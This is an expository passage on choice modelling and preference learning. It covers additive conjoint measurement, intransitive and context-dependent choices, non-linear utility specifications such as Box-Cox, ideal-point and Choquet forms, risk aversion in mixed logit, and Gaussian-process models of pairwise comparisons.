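Narens and Luce recount that in 1940 the majority of a British scientific commission declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible, because the commission found no way to add sensations as we add two weights by putting them in the same pan of a balance. Additive conjoint measurement avoids the need for such an operation by looking at how people trade one attribute against another. Debreu developed it in 1960, and Luce and the statistician John Tukey developed it independently in 1964.

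Suppose a traveller ranks nine buses from 1 (best) to 9 (worst):

| | 2 euros | 4 euros | 6 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 40 minutes | 6 | 7 | 9 |

She prefers a faster bus at every fare and a cheaper bus at every speed, but no additive utility can produce her ranking. She ranks the 30-minute bus at 2 euros above the 20-minute bus at 4 euros, so under an additive utility the drop from 4 to 2 euros would have to outweigh the extra time from 20 to 30 minutes. She also ranks the 40-minute bus at 4 euros above the 30-minute bus at 6 euros, so the drop from 6 to 4 euros would have to outweigh the extra time from 30 to 40 minutes. Together, these imply that the drop from 6 to 2 euros outweighs the extra time from 20 to 40 minutes, so she should rank the 40-minute bus at 2 euros above the 20-minute bus at 6 euros. She ranks the 40-minute bus sixth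 and the 20-minute bus fifth.

Double cancellation is the condition that excludes such rankings. Let v be the contribution of time to utility and w that of the fare. Then

if v(30) + w(2) ≥ v(20) + w(4)

and v(40) + w(4) ≥ v(30) + w(6),

then v(40) + w(2) ≥ v(20) + w(6).

When we add the first two lines, v(30) and w(4) appear on both sides and cancel, which gives the third.

If the traveller swaps her fifth and sixth buses, an additive utility exists, such as one that subtracts 0, 1 and 4 for the three times and 0, 2 and 5.5 for the three fares. No linear utility does, because her choices would require contradictory values. Her preference for 30 minutes at 2 euros over 20 minutes at 4 euros would make 2 euros worth more than ten minutes, while her preference for 30 minutes at 4 euros over 40 minutes at 2 euros would make 2 euros worth less than ten minutes.

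Double cancellation is a necessary condition for an additive utility. To guarantee one for two attributes, theorists add structural conditions, chiefly that we can always offset a change in one attribute by adjusting the other. For three or more attributes, Debreu was able to replace double cancellation with independence, which means that preferences over any group of attributes don't depend on the levels at which we fix the rest. But many real attributes, such as the number of changes on a journey, take only whole-number values. Christophe Gonzales constructed an example showing that independence doesn't guarantee additivity when only two of the attributes are finely adjustable.

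A ranking also contains less information than a set of choice probabilities. The person who chooses in proportion to a + b passes every cancellation test, because a + b and ln(a + b) put the options in the same order. But in a logit model, choice probabilities depend on the size of utility differences, and no additive utility reproduces hers. An analyst may therefore find an interaction even though her ranking of the options is additive.

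### Preferences that run in circles

Some ordinary ways of deciding produce the circular preferences that a utility excludes. Suppose a traveller ignores time differences under three minutes, and her three routes take 30, 28 and 26 minutes and cost 3, 3.50 and 4 euros. She picks the 30-minute route over the 28-minute one, and the 28-minute route over the 26-minute one, because each is cheaper and she ignores the two-minute difference. But she picks the 26-minute route over the 30-minute one because it is four minutes faster.

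Counting the features on which each option is ahead can have the same result. Suppose patient A ranks first on dependents, second on years of life gained and third on waiting time. Patient B ranks second, third and first, and patient C third, first and second. A is ahead of B on two of the three features, B is ahead of C on two, and C is ahead of A on two. Cousins and colleagues want to represent this rule, known as tallying, among other heuristics, but it conflicts with the conditions they use to derive a utility. They simulated five decision-makers, and their model predicted choices better than the alternatives did for all but the one who used tallying. They acknowledge that people sometimes violate transitivity and complementarity, and present their conditions as describing how a person would ideally decide.

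The psychologist Amos Tversky reported intransitive choices in 1969, and others have since found them in everyday spending. Youmbi (2024), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, cites a study in which more than 65 percent of consumers in a Spanish household survey violated transitivity.

Circular choices may not reflect circular preferences, because noise also produces them. Someone who likes three options equally and flips a coin for each pair will choose in a circle a quarter of the time. Pooling people's choices can also create a circle. If a third of travellers rank three routes A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, although no individual has circular preferences.

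Youmbi's own test allows for differences between people. Each person has a preference function r(x, y) instead of a utility, and r(x, y) is positive when the person prefers x to y. A utility is the special case r(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). Youmbi found evidence in British household spending data against the random utility model and in favour of this more general model.

An analyst who wants to allow for circles can also keep the attributes separate but transform their differences. In Tversky's additive difference model, x beats y if the sum

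Σₖ φₖ(vₖ(xₖ) − vₖ(yₖ))

is positive, where k runs over the attributes. If every φₖ is a straight line, this is just an additive utility. A φₖ that is flat near zero makes small differences disappear, as they do for the traveller who ignores two minutes. Pirlot and Bouyssou worked out which preferences fit a family of closely related models, so giving up transitivity doesn't mean giving up all structure.

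### When a third option changes the choice between two others

The conditions so far concern pairs, but people can also depart from a utility when the choice set grows. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example. Offered two city trips, each with free coffee, 70 percent of people choose Paris and 30 percent choose London. When the organiser adds a third trip, to London without coffee, 40 percent choose London with coffee. This increase in an option's popularity after an inferior version of it is added is called the attraction effect.

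Making the utility function non-linear cannot produce this, because each trip's systematic utility still depends only on its own attributes. Under IIA, the logit model keeps the ratio of the probability of choosing London with coffee to that of choosing Paris at 3 to 7.

A different noise distribution wouldn't raise the share of London with coffee above 30 percent either, as long as the noise in one trip's utility doesn't depend on which other trips are available. London with coffee has the highest total utility for anyone who picks it from the three trips, so they would also have picked it from the original two. This argument also covers correlated noise and people whose tastes differ.

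The compromise effect favours an option that becomes the middle one when a new option is added. Suppose travellers split evenly between a slow, cheap bus and a faster, more expensive train. An even faster and more expensive express is then added, and the shares become 30 percent for the bus, 50 percent for the train and 20 percent for the express. The train's share hasn't risen, so the argument about the highest total utility doesn't apply. The logit model still cannot fit these shares, because the ratio of the train's share to the bus's has risen from 1 to 1.67. Analysts usually relax IIA by letting similar options compete more closely, but that would make the express take more passengers from the train than from the bus, the opposite of what happens here.

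### A chooser with stable tastes and imperfect information

De Peuter and colleagues explain context effects while keeping the utility function. They build on a cognitive model by Howes and colleagues (2016), in which a person has stable tastes but doesn't know exactly how much utility each option would give. The person has two imperfect sources of information. The first is an estimate of each option's utility, equal to the true value plus a normally distributed error. The second is a set of comparisons between every pair of options on every attribute. Each comparison gives a result of higher, lower or about equal, and some results are random. The person calculates each option's expected utility from both sources and chooses the option with the highest.

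In the London example, the comparison with the inferior trip gives the person extra evidence. London with coffee ties or wins on every attribute, and options that do so tend to be good, so its expected utility rises, while that of Paris does not. The utility function is the same in both choice sets, but the person has different information about its values.

Computing these expected utilities exactly takes too long for routine fitting, so De Peuter and colleagues trained two neural networks on simulated choosers. The first approximates the expected utilities and the second the choice probabilities. The second network, which they call the computationally rational choice surrogate (CRCS), replaces the logit formula when they estimate the weights. A hybrid version also lets each attribute's weight change with the average attributes of the choice set, an idea from the linear context logit of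 Tomlinson and Benson (2021).

They compared the models on four sets of human choices. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on choices held out from fitting, where lower is better:

| Choices between | Options per choice | Logit | Linear context logit | CRCS | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts, by compactness | 2 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
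| Alternative-fuel cars | 6 | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties, by value | 3 | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The hybrid was best or joint best on three of the four datasets, where its negative log-likelihood was 4 to 7 percent lower than the logit model's. The linear context logit was best on the car data, which De Peuter and colleagues attribute to having too few choice sets to train the first network well. The hotel and property experiments used choice sets designed to provoke context effects, so the gains might be smaller for ordinary choices.

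The district data contain only pairs, so a third option cannot explain the improvement there. Curvature might. Suppose there is a single attribute, whose weight is β plus γ times the average of the two options. The utility difference is then

(β + γ(x + y)/2)(x − y) = β(x − y) + (γ/2)(x² − y²),

which is exactly what a utility with a squared term would give. A weight that shifts with the context can therefore be a curved utility in disguise when people choose between pairs. De Peuter and colleagues used linear utilities throughout, so their results don't separate the two explanations.

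De Peuter and colleagues also checked whether the models recover what people value. Small groups had ranked six sets of districts by compactness, and the researchers compared these rankings with those implied by the fitted utilities. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.16 for the logit model, 0.29 for the linear context logit, 0.62 for CRCS and 0.53 for the hybrid. CRCS recovered the rankings much better than the linear context logit, although it had predicted the district choices less well.

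The size of that advantage is uncertain. De Peuter and colleagues report p < 0.001 from a Wilcoxon test across the six sets, but six pairs of values cannot give a p-value below 1/64, so the test may have counted their 25 repeated fits as separate observations. They also found it essential to constrain the context models' parameters in this test, and for CRCS they used prior knowledge of plausible values to do so.

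In another test on the property data, an algorithm chose up to 25 informative questions for each of 75 participants. Both versions of CRCS predicted the remaining choices better than the other models from the first answer onwards. The linear context logit can learn some of the same effects, but it needs more data because they aren't built in.

CRCS only handles choice sets of a fixed size, and De Peuter and colleagues left varying sizes for later work. Two years later, Cousins and colleagues fitted curved utilities to pairs of patients and used Luce's choice axiom to extend their theory to larger sets. Because the axiom implies IIA, their extension excludes the attraction and compromise effects.

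## Which non-linear forms can an analyst specify in advance?

An analyst who suspects that utility is curved can choose a formula for the curve before looking at the choices, and then estimate only its parameters. Each form in the table replaces the term βx for an attribute x in a linear utility. The third column gives the number of parameters that each form adds.

| Form | Contribution to systematic utility | Added parameters | Linear in the parameters? |
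|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | β ln x | 0 | yes |
| Power | β x^λ | 1 | only for a fixed λ |
| Box-Cox | β (x^λ − 1) / λ | 1 | only for a fixed λ |
| Piecewise linear, L breakpoints | a separate slope on each stretch of x | L | for fixed breakpoints |
| Cubic spline, K knots | a separate cubic on each stretch of x, with smooth joins | K + 2 | for fixed knots |
| One coefficient per level, M levels | βₘ at level m | M − 2 | yes |
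| Quadratic | β₁x + β₂x² | 1 | yes |
| Ideal point | −w (x − a)² | 1 | yes, after multiplying out |
| Product of two attributes | β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ | 1 per pair | yes |
| Gains and losses around r | β_G × gain − β_L × loss | 1 | for a known r |

### Logarithms and powers

Suppose the traveller choosing between the bus (40 minutes, 2 euros) and the train (25 minutes, 5 euros) has the utility

V = −2 × ln(minutes) − 0.2 × euros.

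The train's shorter time adds 2 × ln(40/25) = 0.94 and its higher fare subtracts 0.60, so its utility is 0.34 higher than the alternative's and she takes it with probability 0.58. When she moves out of town and both trips take 80 minutes longer, the same 15-minute saving adds only 2 × ln(120/105) = 0.27. The train's utility is now 0.33 lower than the alternative's, and its probability drops to 0.42, whereas the linear utility gave 0.54 in both cases.

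Her willingness to pay for a minute also falls with the length of the trip. The slope of utility is −2/t in time, for a trip of t minutes, and −0.2 in price, so a small saving is worth

(2/t) / 0.2 = 10/t euros per minute.

The value of saving one minute is 40 cents on a 25-minute trip, 25 cents on a 40-minute trip and 8 cents on a two-hour trip, whereas the linear model gave 25 cents at every length. For a larger saving, we add up these values minute by minute. Cutting the trip from 40 to 25 minutes is worth 10 × ln(40/25) = 4.70 euros, and cutting it from 120 to 105 is worth 1.34 euros, whereas the linear model gives 3.75 euros for both.

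With a logarithm, only ratios matter, so halving a 20-minute trip is worth as much as halving a 200-minute one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if utility depended on the logarithm of price, a free bus would beat every alternative that charged a fare. A power between 0 and 1, such as the square root, is finite at zero and still makes each extra unit count less. A power above 1 makes each extra unit count more, which might suit the minutes a passenger spends standing.

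*Airline Itinerary Choice (Boeing)*, a case study from EPFL in Lausanne, models 3,609 choices among three flights, one of them non-stop. Replacing the fare with its logarithm raised the log-likelihood from −2320.4 to −2283.1 without adding a parameter. Including both raised it to −2271.7, a significant further gain for one more parameter. EPFL rejects this combined model, arguing that two coefficients for cost make no sense. But both coefficients are negative, so the fitted utility falls steeply at low fares and more gently at high ones, which is reasonable.

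### The Box-Cox transform

An analyst may not know whether a straight line or a logarithm is closer to the truth. The transform that George Box and David Cox introduced in 1964 includes both:

x(λ) = (x^λ − 1) / λ if λ ≠ 0, and ln x if λ = 0.

The Box-Cox transform, (x^λ − 1)/λ, is a straight line when λ = 1 and approaches ln x as λ approaches 0. For small λ, x^λ is approximately 1 + λ ln x, so subtracting 1 and dividing by λ leaves ln x. Without those two steps, the curve would flatten out, because x^λ approaches 1 for every positive x.

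The slope of the Box-Cox transform is x^(λ−1), so when travel time t is transformed this way, willingness to pay to save a minute is proportional to t^(λ−1). If λ = 1, it is constant. If λ = 0, it halves when travel time doubles, and if λ = 0.5, it halves only when travel time quadruples.

As Bierlaire notes, estimating λ fits the shape to the data, but utility is then no longer linear in the parameters. The log-likelihood can have several peaks, as Benitez and Vazquez found for Box-Cox utilities in nested logit models, where similar alternatives share part of their noise.

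The attribute must also be positive, but some attributes, such as minutes behind schedule, can be zero or negative. Box and Cox handle this by adding a constant to x before transforming it. Yeo and Johnson's later version accepts any value of x by using one power curve for positive values and another for negative ones, with the same λ in both.

### Straight segments, splines and separate levels

A piecewise linear utility gives each range of an attribute its own slope. Bierlaire places breakpoints at 90, 180 and 270 minutes and divides each trip's minutes among four new variables. A 200-minute trip has 90 minutes in the first, 90 in the second, 20 in the third and none in the fourth. Utility is a weighted sum of these variables. It bends at the breakpoints but never jumps, because each variable reaches its maximum before the next one rises above zero.

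A piecewise linear function requires the analyst to choose breakpoints, and its slope changes abruptly at each one, but people's dislike of travelling doesn't change abruptly at, say, 90 minutes. A cubic spline removes the sharp bends by joining cubic curves so that their slopes and curvatures match at each join, called a knot. With many knots, a spline can take almost any smooth shape, much like the forms that analysts learn from data.

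Surveys often use only a few levels of an attribute, and the analyst can then give each level its own coefficient. Sun and Xu did this with their four consultation prices. One price served as the reference, so the other three each took a coefficient, where a linear form needs only one in total. This form assumes nothing about the shape of the curve, but it gives no prediction for a price between two levels, and with little data a higher price can appear more attractive than a lower one by chance.

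### Quadratic utility and its turning point

The slope of a quadratic utility is β₁ + 2β₂x, so it changes at a constant rate and eventually changes sign. EPFL applied a quadratic, a piecewise linear form and a Box-Cox transform to the travel time of the non-stop flight, and kept the fare linear. The middle columns show how utility changes per extra hour at four flight lengths, calculated from the published coefficients.

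| Form of travel time | 1 hour | 2.5 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −2320.4 |
| Piecewise, breaks at 2 and 3 hours | −0.83 | −0.44 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −2315.0 |
| Quadratic | −0.72 | −0.50 | −0.27 | +0.02 | −2314.4 |
| Box-Cox | −1.24 | −0.44 | −0.26 | −0.16 | −2314.6 |

All three curves fit significantly better than the straight line, but their log-likelihoods are within 0.7 of one another. The estimated λ was −0.14, with a standard error of 0.34, so a simple logarithm of time would have fit about as well. The log-likelihood gain of about 6 is also small compared with the 37 that EPFL obtained by taking the logarithm of the fare. In these data, the choice of attribute to transform affected the fit more than the choice of curve.

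The curves differ most for the shortest and longest flights. The quadratic turns upward at 5.8 hours, which is within the range of the data because the longest flight is 6.35 hours. Above 5.8 hours, it implies that passengers would prefer a longer flight. EPFL points out that the total effect of travel time remains negative, but the effect of an extra minute is still implausible.

Bierlaire (2025), in *Catalog of nonlinear specifications*, fitted similar forms to 10,719 choices between the train, the car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground line. The estimated λ for travel time was 0.55, clearly different from both 0 and 1. A polynomial containing time, its square and its fourth power had one more parameter and fitted much better, with a log-likelihood of −8581.3 against −8626.2. Despite the better fit, its coefficients imply an implausible shape, in which utility stops falling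 at a certain travel time and then rises for a while.

### Ideal points

For some attributes, a turning point is exactly what the analyst wants. If β₂ is negative, we can rewrite the quadratic as

β₁x + β₂x² = −w (x − a)² + constant,

where w = −β₂ and a = −β₁ / (2β₂). The constant is the same for all alternatives, so it cancels. The level a is the person's ideal, and utility falls with the squared distance from it. If a passenger's ideal carriage temperature is 21 degrees and w = 0.1, a carriage at 23 degrees has a utility of −0.4 and one at 18 degrees has −0.9. She chooses the warmer one with probability 0.62.

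*PAL* (2024), a paper on learning from people with differing preferences, credits this ideal-point model to the psychologist Clyde Coombs. The model represents each item as a point in a space of features and assumes that people prefer the items closest to their own ideal point. *As you like it* (2018) emphasizes that, in such a model, too much of a feature can be as undesirable as too little.

With several attributes, the analyst has to choose a way to measure distance. Xu (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, notes that ordinary Euclidean distance rules out interactions between features. The more general Mahalanobis distance allows them by using a matrix M of weights:

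V(x) = −(x − a)ᵀ M (x − a) = −xᵀMx + 2(Ma)ᵀx − constant.

The right-hand side is linear in the entries of M and in the product Ma, but not in a itself. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) replaces this kind of product with a new variable, called a pseudo-ideal point, which turns the problem into a linear regression when the strength of each preference is known. For k attributes, M and Ma together have k(k + 3)/2 parameters, as many as a full quadratic. The ideal-point model is a full quadratic with the added requirement that utility has a single peak.

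The lecture slides *Human Preference Models* mention that exploiting this geometry can sometimes speed up learning but requires a possibly strong assumption about distance. With squared distance, if two items move apart in opposite directions from a fixed midpoint, the difference in their utilities grows in proportion to the gap, so a logit model predicts more certain choices between very different items. According to *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), however, people are usually most confident when the items are a moderate distance apart. Some versions of the model therefore make the noise depend on that distance.

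### Products of attributes

A product lets the weight of one attribute depend on the level of another. Suppose the traveller's utility is

V = −0.05 × minutes − 0.2 × euros + 0.001 × minutes × euros.

The weight of a euro is then −0.2 + 0.001t, which is −0.16 on a 40-minute trip and −0.08 on a two-hour trip. This is consistent with the finding that cost mattered less to Swiss commuters on longer journeys. The probability of choosing the train rises from 0.55 on the short trip to 0.61 on the long one.

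On trips longer than 200 minutes, though, the weight of a euro becomes positive, which implies that the traveller prefers to pay more. Products of attributes can easily reverse an effect in this way outside the range the analyst checked, and sometimes inside it. With k attributes there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair's product can reverse the effects of both attributes.

### Gains and losses around a reference point

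People may judge a trip by comparing it with what they are used to. If the usual trip takes r minutes, the analyst can give minutes saved and minutes lost separate weights:

V = 0.03 × (minutes below r) − 0.07 × (minutes above r) − 0.2 × euros.

For a traveller used to the 40-minute bus, the train is a gain of 15 minutes, worth 0.45. This is less than the 0.60 she loses through the higher fare, so she takes the train with probability 0.46. For a traveller used to the 25-minute train, the bus is a loss of 15 minutes, worth 1.05, so she takes the train with probability 0.61. The two travellers have the same utility function and choice set, but each is more likely to choose the mode she already uses. Psychologists use the term loss aversion for this larger weight on losses.

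An analyst can specify a piecewise linear form whose breakpoint differs between people. In prospect theory, utility can also curve on both sides of the breakpoint, which adds parameters and usually makes utility non-linear in the parameters.

The reference point is difficult to observe, and a change of wording can shift it. Lecture slides from Rutgers describe a choice between radiation and surgery for lung cancer. In one version, all patients survive radiation and 22 percent are alive after five years, while 90 percent survive surgery and 34 percent are alive after five years. Given this version, 18 percent of respondents chose radiation. When the same outcomes were stated as death rates, 49 percent did. A utility computed from the survival rates alone is identical in both versions, so to explain the difference, the analyst must assume that respondents took survival as their starting point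 in one version and death in the other.

### Interactions that cannot reverse a preference: the Choquet integral

*A multinomial probit model with Choquet integral and attribute cut-offs* (Dubey, Cats and colleagues, 2022) allows interactions between attributes while guaranteeing that improving an attribute never lowers utility. The model rescales each attribute to a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and combines the scores with a Choquet integral. The integral has one parameter μ for each set of attributes, which measures the set's importance. The importance is 0 for the empty set and 1 for the full set, and adding an attribute to a set never lowers the set's importance.

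To compute the integral for an alternative, sort its scores from highest to lowest, h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ … ≥ h_G. Let A_g be the set of the g attributes with the highest scores, and let A₀ be the empty set. Then

CI = Σ_g h_g × [μ(A_g) − μ(A_{g−1})].

The weight of each score is the importance that its attribute adds to those ahead of it.

For the bus, the train and the taxi (15 minutes, 12 euros), each attribute's score is proportional to its position between the worst and the best of the three. Let μ(time) = 0.3 and μ(cost) = 0.4.

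| | Time score | Cost score | Choquet integral | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0 | 1 | 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Train | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 | 0.655 |
| Taxi | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.30 | 0.45 |

The weighted sum in the last column uses each attribute's Shapley value, which is the average importance it adds across all orders in which the attributes can be added. Time adds 0.3 if it comes first and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.45, and the value for cost is 0.55. With two attributes, the Choquet integral equals this weighted sum minus half the interaction index times the gap between the two scores. The interaction index here is 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3. The bus and the taxi are each excellent on one attribute and terrible on the other, so their Choquet integrals are 0.15 below their weighted sums, while the balanced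 train's is only 0.015 below.

A negative index would favour alternatives with one outstanding score, and an index of zero gives the weighted sum. If both importances are zero, only the worse score counts.

For fixed scores, the integral is linear in the parameters, but the importances must satisfy the constraints. The number of importances also grows quickly, from 6 for three attributes to 62 for six. The analyst must know in advance which direction is better for each attribute, which rules out attributes such as carriage temperature.

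Dubey and colleagues then add cut-offs. An attribute such as travel time scores 1 below a lower cut-off and 0 above an upper one, and the score falls linearly in between. With cut-offs at 10 and 25 minutes, a 40-minute trip is no worse than a 25-minute trip. The upper cut-off marks the point where further deterioration no longer matters, not a limit beyond which people reject the alternative. Estimating the cut-offs makes utility non-linear in the parameters.

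They applied the model to a survey in which 1,507 New Yorkers each made seven choices between their current way of travelling, Uber and the shared service Uberpool. The integral combined time in the vehicle, time outside it and cost, each per kilometre. The noise was normally distributed and correlated between alternatives.

| Systematic utility | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
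| Weighted sum | 11 | −8995.9 | 18,013.8 |
| Weighted sum with interactions | 15 | −8812.6 | 17,655.2 |
| Choquet, no cut-offs | 15 | −8736.4 | 17,502.7 |
| Choquet, same cut-offs for everyone | 21 | −8752.1 | 17,546.2 |
| Choquet, cut-offs vary by traveller | 34 | −8662.1 | 17,392.1 |
| Choquet, cut-offs vary by traveller and mode | 49 | −8521.1 | 17,140.1 |
| Same, importances also vary by mode | 57 | −8511.7 | 17,137.4 |

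The Choquet integral fits better than the weighted sum with interactions, with 15 parameters in each. Part of this gain may come from the rescaling. Without cut-offs, an attribute's score depends on the other alternatives in the choice set, whereas the weighted sum uses the attributes as measured. With only two alternatives, the faster one always scores 1 on time and the slower one 0, whether they differ by a minute or an hour.

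The rescaling also explains why adding six cut-off parameters made the fit worse. The cut-offs replace these relative scores with fixed ones, so the larger model doesn't contain the smaller one. The fit improved most when the cut-offs could differ between travellers and between modes of travel. The upper cut-off for cost, for instance, was lower for older people and for households earning less than $125,000.

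Cost had the highest Shapley value in every version, between 0.51 and 0.60, but the interactions were less stable. Without cut-offs, the largest interaction index was 0.18, between the two kinds of travel time. With cut-offs, the largest was 0.22 to 0.33, between cost and time outside the vehicle. The analyst's conclusion about which attributes interact therefore depended on how the model transformed each attribute separately.

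Dubey and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with four attributes. When the true utility was a Choquet integral, the Choquet model's AIC was on average 213 lower than that of the weighted sum. When the true utility was a weighted sum, the Choquet model's AIC was 65 higher, which they do not consider substantial. Its ten extra parameters account for only 20 of those points, so the Choquet model also fitted worse, even though it is supposed to include the weighted sum as a special case. A likely reason is that this special case requires the importances of single attributes to sum to 1, while the true weights summed to 0.85. A free scale factor in front of the integral would remove this restriction.

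### Curvature in money as risk aversion

When people choose between gambles, the attributes are sums of money and their probabilities. Expected utility theory values a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. With a power utility, a gamble that pays mₖ with probability pₖ has the value

V = Σₖ pₖ mₖ^r.

If r = 1, only the average payout matters. If r is between 0 and 1, each further dollar adds less utility and the person is risk averse. With r = 0.47, an even chance of 15 dollars or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 15^0.47 = 1.79, while 5 dollars for certain has a utility of 2.13. The person prefers the 5 dollars, although the gamble pays 7.50 dollars on average. They would accept as little as 3.43 dollars for certain instead of the gamble.

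People also tend to overweight small probabilities. Prospect theory represents this by replacing p with a weight w(p). Tversky and Kahneman proposed the form

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

in 1992. With γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. With γ = 0.6, a 1 percent chance counts as nearly 6 percent and an even chance as 42 percent. Someone with these weights would accept 6.23 dollars instead of the even chance of 15 dollars even if r were 1. An analyst who leaves out the weighting function would mistake this for curvature in money.

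### The non-linear mixed logit

McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit model with utility linear in the parameters can approximate any random utility model. But Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2010) point out in *Non-Linear Mixed Logit* that analysts cannot read quantities such as r directly from the linear model's coefficients. They therefore put the expected utility formula into the model and estimate the distribution of r in the population.

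For a person with exponent r, the probability of choosing one gamble over another is the logistic function of the difference in expected utility, divided by a noise parameter s. The log-likelihood is

L = Σₙ ln ∫ [Πₜ Pₙₜ(r)] f(r) dr,

where Pₙₜ(r) is the probability of person n's actual choice in task t, and f is the distribution of r. The integral has no closed form, so the computer draws 250 values of r from f. For each value, it multiplies the probabilities of all the person's choices, and then it averages the 250 products. A search algorithm adjusts the mean and standard deviation of f until L is as high as possible.

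Andersen and colleagues applied this to 63 people who each made 60 choices between gambles with prizes of up to 15 dollars. With a single r for everyone, the estimate was 0.47 and the log-likelihood was −2415.8. Letting r follow a normal distribution raised the log-likelihood to −2193.5. Letting s vary between people as well raised it to −2120.8, and r then had a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.33. Since r and s both affect how decisively a person chooses, an analyst can confuse curvature with noise.

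Sex or age can affect r directly here, so the analyst does not have to multiply these variables by an attribute to keep them from cancelling out. Women were more risk averse than men on average, and their risk attitudes varied more.

With these estimates, the normal distribution implies that about 10 percent of people have a negative r and would prefer less money to more. Andersen and colleagues replaced it with a bounded distribution that almost eliminates negative values. The log-likelihood rose by only 1.5 with two more parameters, so the case for the bounded distribution rests on economic theory much more than on fit.

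In a second application, Andersen and colleagues estimated risk aversion and impatience together, using data on 253 people who chose between gambles and between earlier and later payments. Suppose someone is indifferent between 100 kroner today and 120 in a year. If utility is linear in money, this person discounts the future at 20 percent a year. If utility is the square root of money, 120 kroner provides only 9.5 percent more utility than 100, so the discount rate is 9.5 percent (ignoring other income). Assuming linear utility would therefore make people look more impatient than they are. Allowing for curvature, they estimated an average discount rate of 9.7 percent and a median of 8.0 percent.

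The econometrician Rosa Matzkin argued in 1992 that parametric assumptions of this kind are "almost never justified", because economic theory doesn't determine the formula. Andersen and colleagues reply that measuring risk aversion requires a formula with a parameter for it, and that methods that assume less could not yet provide that measure in practice. They accept that the formula needs testing. Choices between prizes of up to 15 dollars cannot test the power form's predictions for much larger prizes. Under the power form, a person gives up the same share of a prize at every scale, so someone who would take 3.43 dollars instead of an even chance of 15 dollars would also take 343,000 dollars instead of an even chance of 1.5 million.

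## How can the shape of the utility function be learned from the choices themselves?

Choosing a formula in advance rules out every shape the formula cannot take. An ideal-point utility has one peak, so no parameter values can make it match a true utility with three. An analyst can instead assume only that similar options have similar utilities, which is the idea behind Gaussian processes. Another option is a neural network, a formula with so many adjustable weights that it can approximate almost any shape.

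### A probability distribution over utility functions

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, treat the whole utility function as unknown and random. Before seeing the choices, the analyst assigns a probability distribution, called the prior, to the possible functions. The analyst then uses the recorded choices to update the prior to a posterior, which gives more probability to functions that explain the choices well.

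A Gaussian process is a prior of this kind. For any finite list of options, it gives their utilities a joint normal distribution. The mean is usually zero for every option, so the prior favours none of them. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the utilities of any two options. A common choice, for a single attribute x, is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)),

where ℓ, the length scale, determines how quickly utility can change.

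*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) illustrates the method with an invented person, Alice, who compares room temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees. Her utility has three peaks, one each for exercising, working and relaxing at home. The tutorial sets ℓ to 1.5 degrees, so the correlation between the utilities of two temperatures is 0.80 when they are one degree apart, 0.41 at two degrees, 0.14 at three and almost zero at five. A utility function drawn from this prior can have several peaks, but it rarely jumps between neighbouring temperatures.

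### What a single comparison reveals

The next ingredient is the likelihood, the probability of the recorded choices given a particular utility function. Chu and Ghahramani use the probit model, with noise of standard deviation σ in each option's utility:

P(x over y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / (√2 σ)).

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of these probabilities over all recorded comparisons.

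Suppose Alice makes no errors and has told us only that she prefers 20 degrees to 15. The posterior then excludes every function in which 15 has the higher utility. The expected utility of 20 degrees rises from 0 to 0.56, and that of 15 falls to −0.56. Because the utilities of nearby temperatures are correlated, the expected utility of 19 degrees rises to 0.44 and that of 16 falls to −0.44. We can predict that Alice prefers 19 degrees to 16 with probability 0.81, although she has never compared them. The probability that she prefers 24 degrees to 25 is 0.51, because her answer gives almost no information about temperatures that far away.

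Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated 19 comparisons, none of which involved 18 degrees, and asked whether Alice would prefer 20 degrees to 18. The posterior gave both answers substantial probability. After 40 comparisons, still without that pair, it gave the correct answer, 20 degrees, a probability close to 1. The example shows that a moderate number of comparisons can reveal a shape with several peaks, but it is an easy case because there is only one attribute and the researchers fixed the length scale at a reasonable value.

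### Approximating the posterior

With many comparisons, the posterior has no simple closed form. Chu and Ghahramani first find its peak, the list of utilities u that minimizes

S(u) = −Σₖ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ uᵀΣ⁻¹u.

Here zₖ is the utility difference in comparison k, divided by √2 σ, and Σ is the matrix of covariances from the kernel. The first term is the negative log-likelihood. The second is a penalty from the prior, which is large when similar options have very different utilities. For two temperatures one degree apart, utilities of 1 and 1 give a penalty of 0.56, while utilities of 1 and −1 give 5.0. For two temperatures ten degrees apart, the penalty is 1 for both pairs of utilities.

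Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. They then approximate the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature at that peak (the Laplace approximation).

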